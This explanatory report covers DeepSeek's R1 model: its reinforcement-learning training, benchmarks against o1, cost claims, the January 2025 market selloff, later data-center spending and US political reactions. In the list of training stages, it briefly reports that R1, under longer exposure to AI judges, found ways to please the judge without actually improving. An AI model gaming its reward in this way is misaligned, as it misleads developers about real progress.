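# DeepSeek R1 and US–China AI Competition: What One Model Release Changed

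## What did DeepSeek release, and how close was it to the best American models?

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anyone could download and run it, and DeepSeek also sold access for a small fraction of what OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, charged for its comparable model, o1. A week after the release, shares in the American chip designer Nvidia fell 17% in one trading day. Americans were soon citing R1 in arguments about chip sales, safety rules and competition with China, though some of what followed would have happened without it.

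R1 is a reasoning model, which means its developers used trial-and-error training to make it write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. It is also an open-weight model, meaning that its trained numerical parameters are public, although DeepSeek did not release the training data.

### V3, the model underneath

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general-purpose model it had released in December 2024. According to the company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main stage of training, in which V3 learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a routing step picks a few sub-networks to process each token, so the model needs far less computation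 than its size suggests. DeepSeek saved more by doing much of the arithmetic in low-precision 8-bit numbers and by compressing the intermediate results that the model stores while it writes.

In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the standard American models of 2024, though it trailed both in English factual knowledge and was slightly behind Claude in software engineering.

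US export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and other countries, or require a licence for it. Nvidia made the H800 chip to comply with the first of these limits. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a tighter rule barred the H800's sale to China in 2023.

### How reinforcement learning turned V3 into R1

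DeepSeek described the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper it posted in January 2025 and later revised. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version that September, titled *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The first step produced an experimental model, R1-Zero. Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The unimproved V3, asked 16 times, writes 16 different attempts, and perhaps four of them are right. A simple program compares each final answer with the reference and awards 1 or 0 (for programming problems it runs the code against tests), and there is a further reward for laying the answer out in the required format. Nobody grades the reasoning itself. Each attempt then gets a score relative to its group:

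score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Ignoring the format reward, four right attempts out of 16 give an average reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right attempts then score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the right ones more likely and attempts like the wrong ones less likely, with a limit on how far each update can go. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the question contributes nothing to training. DeepSeek calls this procedure group relative policy optimization. Its practical advantage is that the group average replaces the second large network that the older standard method needs to estimate how well an attempt is going.

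DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer. The model started going back over its own steps, and after about step 8,000 it suddenly began using the word "wait" often in its working. At this stage DeepSeek had shown it no human examples of how to reason. But DeepSeek says in the revised paper that V3's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model had already been trained on plenty of worked reasoning.

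R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese and its working was hard to follow. So DeepSeek went back to the V3 base model and built R1 in several stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable worked solutions. R1-Zero had drafted these, and human annotators and V3 had cleaned them up. The AIME score of the resulting model was only 59.0%.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for sticking to one language. The score recovered to 74.0%.
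3. It had this improved model write solutions in bulk, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 samples of ordinary writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned on the lot.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning in which other models judged helpfulness and harmlessness. Those judges came in only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer exposure the model found ways to please the judge without getting better.

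The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, barely above R1-Zero, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. The extra training stages mainly improved usability. The score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers everyday requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

DeepSeek also released six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which it had trained on the 800,000 samples. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model is called distillation.

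### R1 against o1

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces | programming contests (rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing real software faults | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
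| SimpleQA | recall of facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek reported these figures in *DeepSeek-R1*. It copied the o1 scores from OpenAI's published results because it had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so small differences between the columns mean little. DeepSeek also admits that its filter for removing test questions from the training data would miss reworded questions.

Some outside evidence came almost at once from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, after a correction for length and formatting. This ranking didn't rely on DeepSeek's own testing, but votes measure what people like, which isn't quite the same as what is correct.

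R1 matched o1 on tasks where a program can check the answer, but trailed it on factual questions and some practical coding. o1 was the right comparison because, from its release on 17 December 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, it held the record among reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI produces this index by combining many tests into one number. R1 arrived five weeks after the full o1 and a little over four months after OpenAI first previewed o1 in September. Release dates are a rough guide to what each company could do, since a company may have a better model it hasn't released.

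R1 differed from the leading American models more in price than in scores. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026), a study by a Bank of Italy economist, lists R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1-preview. o1-preview therefore cost about 27 times as much for both input and output. Even GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, cost more than four times as much as R1. Because R1's weights were public, any firm with rented chips could offer the model in competition with DeepSeek, which limited what anyone could charge for it.

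The 27-fold price difference doesn't show that R1 was 27 times cheaper to run, and it is even weaker evidence about the cost of building it. OpenAI's price included whatever margin the company chose to take while it had few competitors, and reasoning models differ a good deal in how many tokens they use on the same problem.

### What the cost figures count

Two figures for the cost of building the models were widely reported around the world: $5.576 million and $294,000. Each is the number of chip-hours used multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

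| Stage | H800 chip-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $0.202 million |
| R1: making the training samples | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $0.082 million |

The first three lines add up to $5.576 million and the last three to $294,000, so R1 cost about $5.9 million in total. The last three lines cover everything that made R1 a reasoning model and account for 5% of that total.

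DeepSeek's training cost figures exclude wages and the price of buying the chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure also leaves out earlier research and all the trial runs on architecture, algorithms and data. The R1 figure likewise omits the experiments on a smaller model, for which DeepSeek used a different chip, the A100. In V3's final tuning, DeepSeek distilled reasoning from an earlier model of the R1 series, but the V3 cost table has no line for training that model.

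Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, cited a report that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100 generation, worth roughly $1 billion. He did so in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the week of the market fall, and said he could not confirm the number. If the number is anywhere near right, the $6 million is a small fraction of DeepSeek's total spending.

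Figures for American models that also cover only computing are still much higher. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index of $79 million for GPT-4, $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. However, outsiders made those estimates, while DeepSeek reported its own figure.

The two figures also became public at different times. The V3 figure came out in December 2024. CTV News reported in September 2025, in *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, that the $294,000 figure was the first estimate of R1's training cost DeepSeek had released, so nobody who sold shares in January 2025 was reacting to it.

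According to press reports in January 2025, researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had in effect paid part of the cost of developing R1. DeepSeek told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested the published method was good enough without copying. Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand". DeepSeek disclosed its method but not its training data, so outsiders can't settle the question.

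### Was V3 cheaper than anyone should have expected?

Amodei makes the best-known case against treating DeepSeek's progress as exceptional. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he argues that V3 was roughly in line with the ordinary fall in costs. He had published the essay by 29 January 2025, when Simon Willison (2025) linked to it in a blog entry of the same name.

The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls every year as methods and chips improve. Amodei guesses that it now falls about fourfold a year. American models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about a year old by the end of 2024, so a model of equal quality should by then have cost about a quarter as much. Amodei also puts V3 about a factor of two behind Sonnet on the scaling curve, which means that an American developer could have matched V3 with half the computing that went into Sonnet. Together, the two factors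 imply that a model as good as V3, built at the end of 2024, should have cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet.

V3 was cheaper than the trend predicted only if Sonnet cost more than eight times V3's $5.576 million, or about $45 million. Amodei gives Sonnet's cost only as "a few $10M's", and he judged V3 "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The inputs are uncertain. The fourfold annual rate is a guess. He starts from his own team's published 2020 estimate of 1.68 a year and raises it because he thinks progress has sped up and because the estimate left out hardware and efficiency. He introduces the factor of two with "let's say". The one-year gap is also longer than the 7 to 10 months by which, elsewhere in the same essay, he puts the American models ahead of V3. At fourfold a year, 7 to 10 months gives a saving of 2.2 to 3.2 times, which lowers the expected ratio from eight to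 between 4.5 and 6.3 and the break-even cost for Sonnet to between $25 million and $35 million. At the old rate of 1.68 over a full year, the break-even cost would be $19 million. Sonnet's cost of "a few" tens of millions could be above or below most of these figures.

He also had reasons to want this answer. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and he knew what Sonnet cost but withheld the figure. His essay was also written to defend chip export controls, which was easier to do if DeepSeek had done nothing extraordinary. But he did give DeepSeek some credit, calling V3 "the real innovation" and finding it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

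The modest version of his claim holds up even under assumptions unfavorable to it. If Sonnet cost $40 million and costs fall by a factor of only 1.68 a year, V3 cost about half what the trend predicted. That would be good engineering, but a much smaller saving than the popular contrast between $6 million and billions suggests. Independent evidence about the design also supports him. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, traces the mixture of experts back to a Google translation system of 2020, through the Mixtral model of January 2024 and a paper that DeepSeek itself published that month. People who read the literature could therefore have known about the architecture a year in advance, though not about the price.

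Amodei was less impressed by R1. He thought it was essentially a replication of o1, possible only because reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought enormous gains. He supposed that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap", and the $294,000 figure DeepSeek gave eight months later supported him. His essay does not discuss R1-Zero, however, and a reader of *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a copy on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the big laboratories had already known that result or whether he was playing it down. It's a fair question, because OpenAI had not published how it made o1, and R1 could teach other researchers a method even if its cost was on trend. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models might have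 drawn on R1 in one way or another.

### The gap since then

Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, including after R1's release. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. R1 came out a little over four months after the o1 preview, which would put it near the low end of that range.

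Figures from 2026 suggest a smaller gap. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on its index, though the split between open and closed models only partly matches the one between Chinese and American models. The estimate in months also depends on the method. The top of the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that estimates differ because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. One can measure back to the leading model that scored just above the trailing one, or to the one that scored just below it, or fit smooth lines through both series.

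The smallest estimate of the gap comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Even a small percentage can represent a lot of time. On Epoch's scale, which is quite different, OpenAI's advance from o1 to GPT-5.2 took a year and comes to about 7%.

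In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Taboga reports that it ranked third on a widely used index from Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. China again had a model close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given date), but this one was not cheap. Moonshot charged $3 and $15 per million tokens, more than some slightly weaker American and Chinese models cost.

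### The release and the shock

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Share prices moved mainly between Friday 24 and Monday 27 January, after app usage figures and outside analyses of the model had circulated. The $5.576 million figure had by then been public for about a month. Amodei suspected that R1 caught on largely because users could watch it reason, whereas OpenAI showed only o1's final answer. That was an interface choice and had little to do with the model's capability.

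From here on, a "competitive shock" means sudden news that a rival is closer, cheaper or faster than people believed. The shock happens when people change their minds, so for most investors and politicians the R1 shock came on 24–27 January, not on the 20th. A "risky choice" gives up some margin of safety for speed or advantage, as when a developer cuts its testing short or a government refuses a joint limit. If one shock makes several such choices more likely, so that they tend to occur together, it is their "common cause".

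Whether R1 caused something depends on what would have happened without it, and the best evidence for that is what people had announced beforehand. Decisions made public in the four days between the release and the shock are harder to judge. A plan that a company unveiled on 21 January, or an order that a president signed on the 23rd, came after R1's release but before most of the world had reacted to it. R1 could have influenced such a decision only through the few people who were already paying attention.

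## Why did technology shares fall, and did investment plans change?

A forecast of AI chip sales comes down to a multiplication:

computing needed = amount of AI work people want done × computing per unit of work

Before R1, investors assumed any model near the frontier needed a lot of computing power, and they priced Nvidia's shares accordingly. R1 suggested such a model might need much less. If demand for AI stayed the same, forecasts of chip sales were too high, and so were forecasts for companies that build or power data centers.

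Taboga, relying on market commentary from the time, attributes at least part of the fall to this reasoning. He says investors reacted more to DeepSeek's claims about cost than to R1's abilities. A Barron's article carried by Mint (2026) a year later said investors had mistakenly taken the $5.6 million training figure as evidence that expensive Nvidia chips were becoming obsolete. Even if that figure had covered all of DeepSeek's costs, the conclusion would have held only if the amount of AI work stayed roughly the same, which nobody had shown.

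Mainstream attention to R1 peaked on Monday 27 January, according to the study *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store.

### What fell on 27 January

Taboga measures price changes over a single trading day, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Researchers call this measurement period around an event the event window.

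| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| Semiconductor companies worldwide | −12.0% |
| SOX (US-listed semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
| Tencent | +1.4% |
| Meta | +1.9% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% |

Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter that Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value in a day. That was about a fifth of the nearly $3 trillion it had gained over the previous three years.

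Shares in some electricity companies fell even further. NBC San Diego (2025) reported that the power producer Vistra closed nearly 30% lower, and that Constellation Energy, Talen Energy and GE Vernova each fell more than 20%. The natural gas producer EQT lost almost 10%. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that uranium producers fell too, and suggested that DeepSeek's chatbot might need as little as a tenth of the electricity its American rivals use.

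Like Nvidia, the uranium companies whose shares fell had expected business from new data centers. Investors seem to have worried more about demand for those data centers than about American AI companies losing customers to DeepSeek. If lost customers had been the main fear, the big companies with their own models should have fallen most. But Meta rose, Amazon barely moved, and Microsoft fell only slightly more than the S&P 500. All three buy enormous amounts of computing and might save money if AI needed less of it.

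Alphabet fits the pattern less well. It buys computing on a similar scale, but its shares still fell 4.2%, perhaps because investors worried about its search engine or its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models competed most directly with R1, had no listed shares, so the day's prices are little guide to what investors thought of their prospects. The pattern is good evidence that investors changed their minds about demand for computing, but much weaker evidence that they had stopped believing in the American lead.

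### Raw and abnormal returns

Taboga's figures are raw returns, meaning plain percentage changes in price. A raw return mixes the effect of an event with everything else that moved the share that day. Economists who want the effect of the event alone estimate what the share would have done without it, then subtract that estimate. The remainder is the abnormal return. In the simplest version:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

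Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return on days when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a few months of prices before the event.

Suppose a chip company has an α of zero and a β of 1.6, and its shares fall 10% on a day when the market falls 1.5%. The formula predicts a fall of 1.6 × 1.5% = 2.4%, so the abnormal return is −10% + 2.4% = −7.6%. Had the shares fallen only 2.4%, the drop would have looked like bad news about the company, but the abnormal return would have been zero. For an event that lasts several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return.

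Adjusting for the market and other common influences on share prices can change the measured effect of a model release a lot. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied frontier model releases between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the five days around a release, the shares most sensitive to growth in AI use outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7%. After the adjustment, the gap was 0.9%, and the statistical evidence for it was much weaker.

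This method is hard to apply to R1 because the news was big enough to move the market. Nvidia makes up a large part of both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, so subtracting the market's fall also removes some of the effect being measured. The formula also does not remove the effect of other news about the same company on the same day.

Taboga warns readers that he makes no adjustment to his figures. The window fell in earnings season, when company results move share prices for reasons unrelated to R1. He calls the exact boundaries of his windows somewhat arbitrary. Other news could have deepened or softened the falls, so he does not call the figures causal or treat them even as an upper limit on R1's effect.

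Chipmakers, power producers and uranium companies all fell steeply on the same Monday, which earnings season explains poorly. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) traced the selloff to DeepSeek that evening. The size of R1's effect is less certain, and its effect on Nvidia's share price cannot be put at exactly 17.0% rather than 14% or 19%.

### What the event studies found

The most detailed event study of R1 is *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper by a doctoral student. It focuses on companies that use AI, which got much less attention than Nvidia. Zhao took 3,474 listed American companies, excluding AI developers and computer hardware makers, and checked whether each had mentioned generative AI on an earnings call in 2023 or 2024. From 21 to 28 January, the 733 companies that had done so earned cumulative abnormal returns about 1.2 percentage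 points higher than the rest, after controls for industry, size, profitability and several other characteristics.

Zhao examined AI developers and hardware makers as a separate group. Their cumulative abnormal return averaged −4.6%, and the companies that had talked about generative AI did worse than those that hadn't. Investors seem to have expected cheaper AI to help companies that might use it and hurt many of those that supplied it.

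Differences between companies support this interpretation. The gain was larger among companies short of money, for which price matters more. It was also larger in research-heavy and service industries, where companies may worry about sending confidential data to an outside AI provider. They can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

Zhao also ran two checks that should show no effect if the method is sound, and neither showed one. One repeated the test on the days before R1, and the other sorted companies by whether they had talked about tariffs. The result also held in a shorter window, 24–28 January. Unlike the longer window, this one excludes 21 January, when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a huge American data-center project.

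However, all 3,474 companies went through the same week, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Any other news that favored software and service companies that week would produce a similar result. Zhao also multiplies the 1.2% by the 733 companies' combined value of $16.7 trillion to estimate a gain of about $200 billion. Because the 1.2% is a difference between two groups, that estimate is right only if R1 had no effect on the companies in the comparison group.

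*Silicon Disruption* (2025), a conference paper, also reports a statistically significant negative reaction in American semiconductor shares.

In China, shares in companies that supply computing appear to have risen. Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, studied 152 AI-related companies listed in mainland China, using the formula above and 120 trading days of earlier prices. Over the ten trading days after the release, the average cumulative abnormal return was 15.1% for the 38 companies that supplied computing and 4.9% for the 99 that applied AI in areas such as education and healthcare. By day 20, the average had risen to 28.7% for the suppliers and fallen to −1.4% for the second group.

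But Li's results depend heavily on the choice of market index. The full sample gained 3.6% over 20 days relative to the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, but lost 4.2% relative to the broader CSI 1000. Li presents the second test as confirming the first, which is hard to accept when a gain has become a loss. He also counts each company once for every day in an 11-day window, which turns 152 companies into 1,672 observations and makes the results look much more certain than they are.

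If the rise in Chinese computing shares was real, investors there may have expected a good, cheap Chinese model to create enough new AI work in China to outweigh the saving in computing per task. Li gives a similar explanation, that demand for computing in China still exceeded supply.

Bond yields suggest that openness may matter to investors. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, including DeepSeek's. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points in the window from 15 trading days before a typical closed release to 15 days after it, and rose by about as much around a typical open-weight release. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open-weight developers. One of several explanations he offers is that open models encourage companies to borrow and invest in their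 own AI systems. The study can't isolate R1's effect, and its results for technology shares are too noisy to add much.

### The comparison with Kimi K3

Kimi K3 lacked R1's huge price advantage. Running one standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, against $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Taboga measures the market's reaction to K3 from the close on 15 July 2026 to the close on 17 July. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, almost exactly as much as after R1. But Nvidia lost only 4.6% and the SOX index only 5.8%. The largest losses in his comparison were at two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI (−35.1%) and MiniMax (−17.1%). Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index. Larger Chinese companies that also publish open-weight models, but have other businesses to rely on, did much better: Alibaba lost 0.7%, Tencent lost 1.3% and Xiaomi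 gained 3.9%.

Taboga concludes that R1 suggested AI needed less computing than people thought, whereas K3 added one more supplier at roughly the existing price, which was bad for companies with a similar product and little else to sell.

This is plausible, but the comparison is flawed because Zhipu and MiniMax were not publicly traded in January 2025, so their shares could not have fallen after R1. Nvidia is a fairer test because it traded in both periods. It fell almost six times as much as the Nasdaq 100 after R1, but only one and a half times as much after K3. The K3 period is harder to interpret because it overlapped with a wider reassessment of semiconductor shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. Even so, the difference in Nvidia's fall relative to the index is large and consistent with Taboga's claim.

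### Did companies spend less?

If investors had been right about chip demand, the largest buyers should have cut their plans for data centers. They didn't.

Several of those plans were announced before share prices fell on 27 January. Microsoft had said at the start of the month that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year to June 2025. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate on 21 January, with a stated goal of investing $500 billion over four years. Mark Zuckerberg gave Meta's plan for 2025, $60–65 billion, on Friday 24 January, the last trading day before the fall. R1 had been released on 20 January, but the Stargate and Meta plans would have taken much longer than four days to prepare.

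Spending plans announced after the sell-off are better evidence, and they show that the computing suppliers' main customers still intended to spend more. Meta kept its planned spending range when it reported results on 29 January. Alphabet said on 4 February that it expected capital spending of about $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon indicated about $100 billion two days later, both well above what the companies had spent in 2024.

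Together the four plans came to roughly $320 billion, though Microsoft's covers a different 12 months. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' actual spending for 2025 at $410 billion, and their plans for 2026, after they reported first-quarter results, at $725 billion. In January 2026 analysts had expected a little over $520 billion from the big data-center companies, according to the Barron's article.

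Nvidia's revenue also rose, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later, according to Taboga. Fortune reported revenue of $96 billion for the quarter to July 2026 in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). To that extent, the people on Wall Street who had called the fall in share prices excessive were right. Confino (2025) reported their view the day after the fall in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*.

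R1 didn't cause a visible cut in spending. It may have caused an increase, since a company frightened by a rival might well build faster, and spending did rise later. But spending was already rising steeply before R1, and the companies had many other reasons to raise it over the following 18 months. The totals alone aren't enough to tell whether R1 contributed to the increases.

### The Jevons argument

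Many people explain the rise in spending with an argument from the English economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because people found so many new uses for cheaper steam power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI as the selloff began, though he had a stake in the argument because Microsoft was planning $80 billion of data centers.

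The argument depends on how much more people use AI when its price falls. Suppose the computing needed for each task falls to a tenth. Total computing then falls by half if people want five times as many tasks, but doubles if they want 20 times as many. The selloff made sense if use was going to grow only a little, and Jevons's argument applies only if use grows enough to outweigh the reduction in computing per task.

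Use of AI has grown. Taboga reports estimates from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models. Weekly use there rose about a hundredfold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from the four leading American developers grew almost fortyfold. But Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and they think developers and other sophisticated users are overrepresented on it. Some of the growth must also come from OpenRouter becoming more popular.

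The growth in Nvidia's revenue shows that demand for chips rose after AI became more efficient. It doesn't establish that demand rose because of the efficiency, as Taboga implies by calling the growth "Jevons paradox in practice". Models also became more capable over the same period, and companies began using them as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and consume far more tokens than a chatbot does. Demand for chips could have risen for those reasons even if efficiency had not improved. Showing a Jevons effect would require an estimate of how much extra use the lower prices caused, which a count of tokens doesn't provide.

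The argument also does not show that the spending was wise. Companies buy chips based on forecasts, so high sales at Nvidia show that its customers expect demand, but they could be wrong. Nor does the argument show who earns the money. Use of American closed models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold, while their share of its traffic fell from 64% to 23%. The Barron's article argued that American technology shares were now in greater danger from investors slowly realizing that Chinese companies were undercutting their American rivals than from another sudden shock like R1.

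## Did American politicians talk about AI and China differently after R1?

American politicians and their advisers had described AI as a race with China for years before R1. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, warned in its March 2021 final report that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The commission thought China could become the world's AI leader within a decade. In November 2024, two months before R1, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which also advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people.

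Rivalry with China had also shaped policy before R1. The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group critical of such restrictions, lists 2018 laws on exports and foreign investment, chip controls that began in 2022 and grew in each of the next two years, and an order by President Joe Biden restricting American investment abroad.

R1 could still have made politicians mention China more often, think it was closer to the US in AI, or want different policies. Any of these changes could have happened without the others. For example, a senator who had warned about China every week since 2021 could have changed her mind about the size of the gap and kept asking for the same bill.

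### From the "wake-up call" to Paris

On 27 January 2025, the day of the market fall, Donald Trump told House Republicans in Florida that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries", which had to be "laser-focused on competing to win". He had just told them about revoking Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations". These quotations are from the official transcript in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents.

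The rest of the passage was much more relaxed. Trump used the word "positive" four times about cheaper AI, said nobody really knew whether the claims about DeepSeek were true, and told his audience "We're always first." The next day, his press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the National Security Council was "looking into" DeepSeek, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). But when a reporter asked Trump on 7 February whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, he said no and called the prospect of cheaper AI "a very good development, not a bad development", according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba of Japan* (2025).

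David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that R1 "shows that the AI race will be very competitive" and that "we can't be complacent". He also claimed that R1 proved Trump right to rescind Biden's AI safety rules, which he thought had held American companies back while China had no similar rules. Meyer (2025) points out in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

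Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, compared R1 with Sputnik, the satellite with which the Soviet Union surprised Americans in 1957. On Monday 27 January, he told the Senate that people were calling the news AI's "Sputnik moment" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record, 2025). The next day he gave a longer speech, which his party published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said DeepSeek had made it "all but official" that China "is catching up with the U.S. on AI". If America fell behind on AI, he said, it would fall behind everywhere, and it would be far worse if China reached AGI first. Schumer was reacting to the shock over R1 and spoke as if DeepSeek had announced the model that Monday, though it had come out a week earlier.

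Vice President JD Vance opened his speech at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). He wanted countries to build power plants and chip factories instead. He also argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

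Adamson and Madhani (2025), reporting for the Associated Press, described Vance's speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks. The 2,364-word speech mentions neither China nor DeepSeek. Vance warned that "authoritarian regimes" export cheap, subsidized technology to get into other countries' information systems, and said that "if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product". Some listeners may have thought of DeepSeek's free app, but his examples were security cameras and 5G equipment. American officials had been warning allies about Chinese versions of both for years.

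The "hand-wringing" line on its own makes Vance sound more dismissive of safety concerns than he was. He added that this didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", according to *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an approving opinion piece.

Vance would probably have given much the same speech without R1. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he had already argued that large AI companies might be asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competition. The administration had also revoked Biden's order on 20 January, before R1 had attracted much attention in Washington.

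### Which part of the language changed

A researcher could test whether politicians mentioned China more often after R1 by counting mentions in congressional speeches and hearings for a year or two before the release and some months after it. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder have published a text analysis of the episode, which they summarize in a Tech Policy Press essay, *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026). They compared how the US government, Chinese state media, Reddit users and users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, talked about DeepSeek in the months after the release. Because the analysis covers only those months, it can show how the four groups differed but not whether any of them had talked differently about China before R1.

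Even a good count of how often politicians mentioned China would be hard to interpret, because Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1 and a new Congress had begun work earlier that month. If mentions rose in February 2025, the change of government could explain the rise as easily as R1 could.

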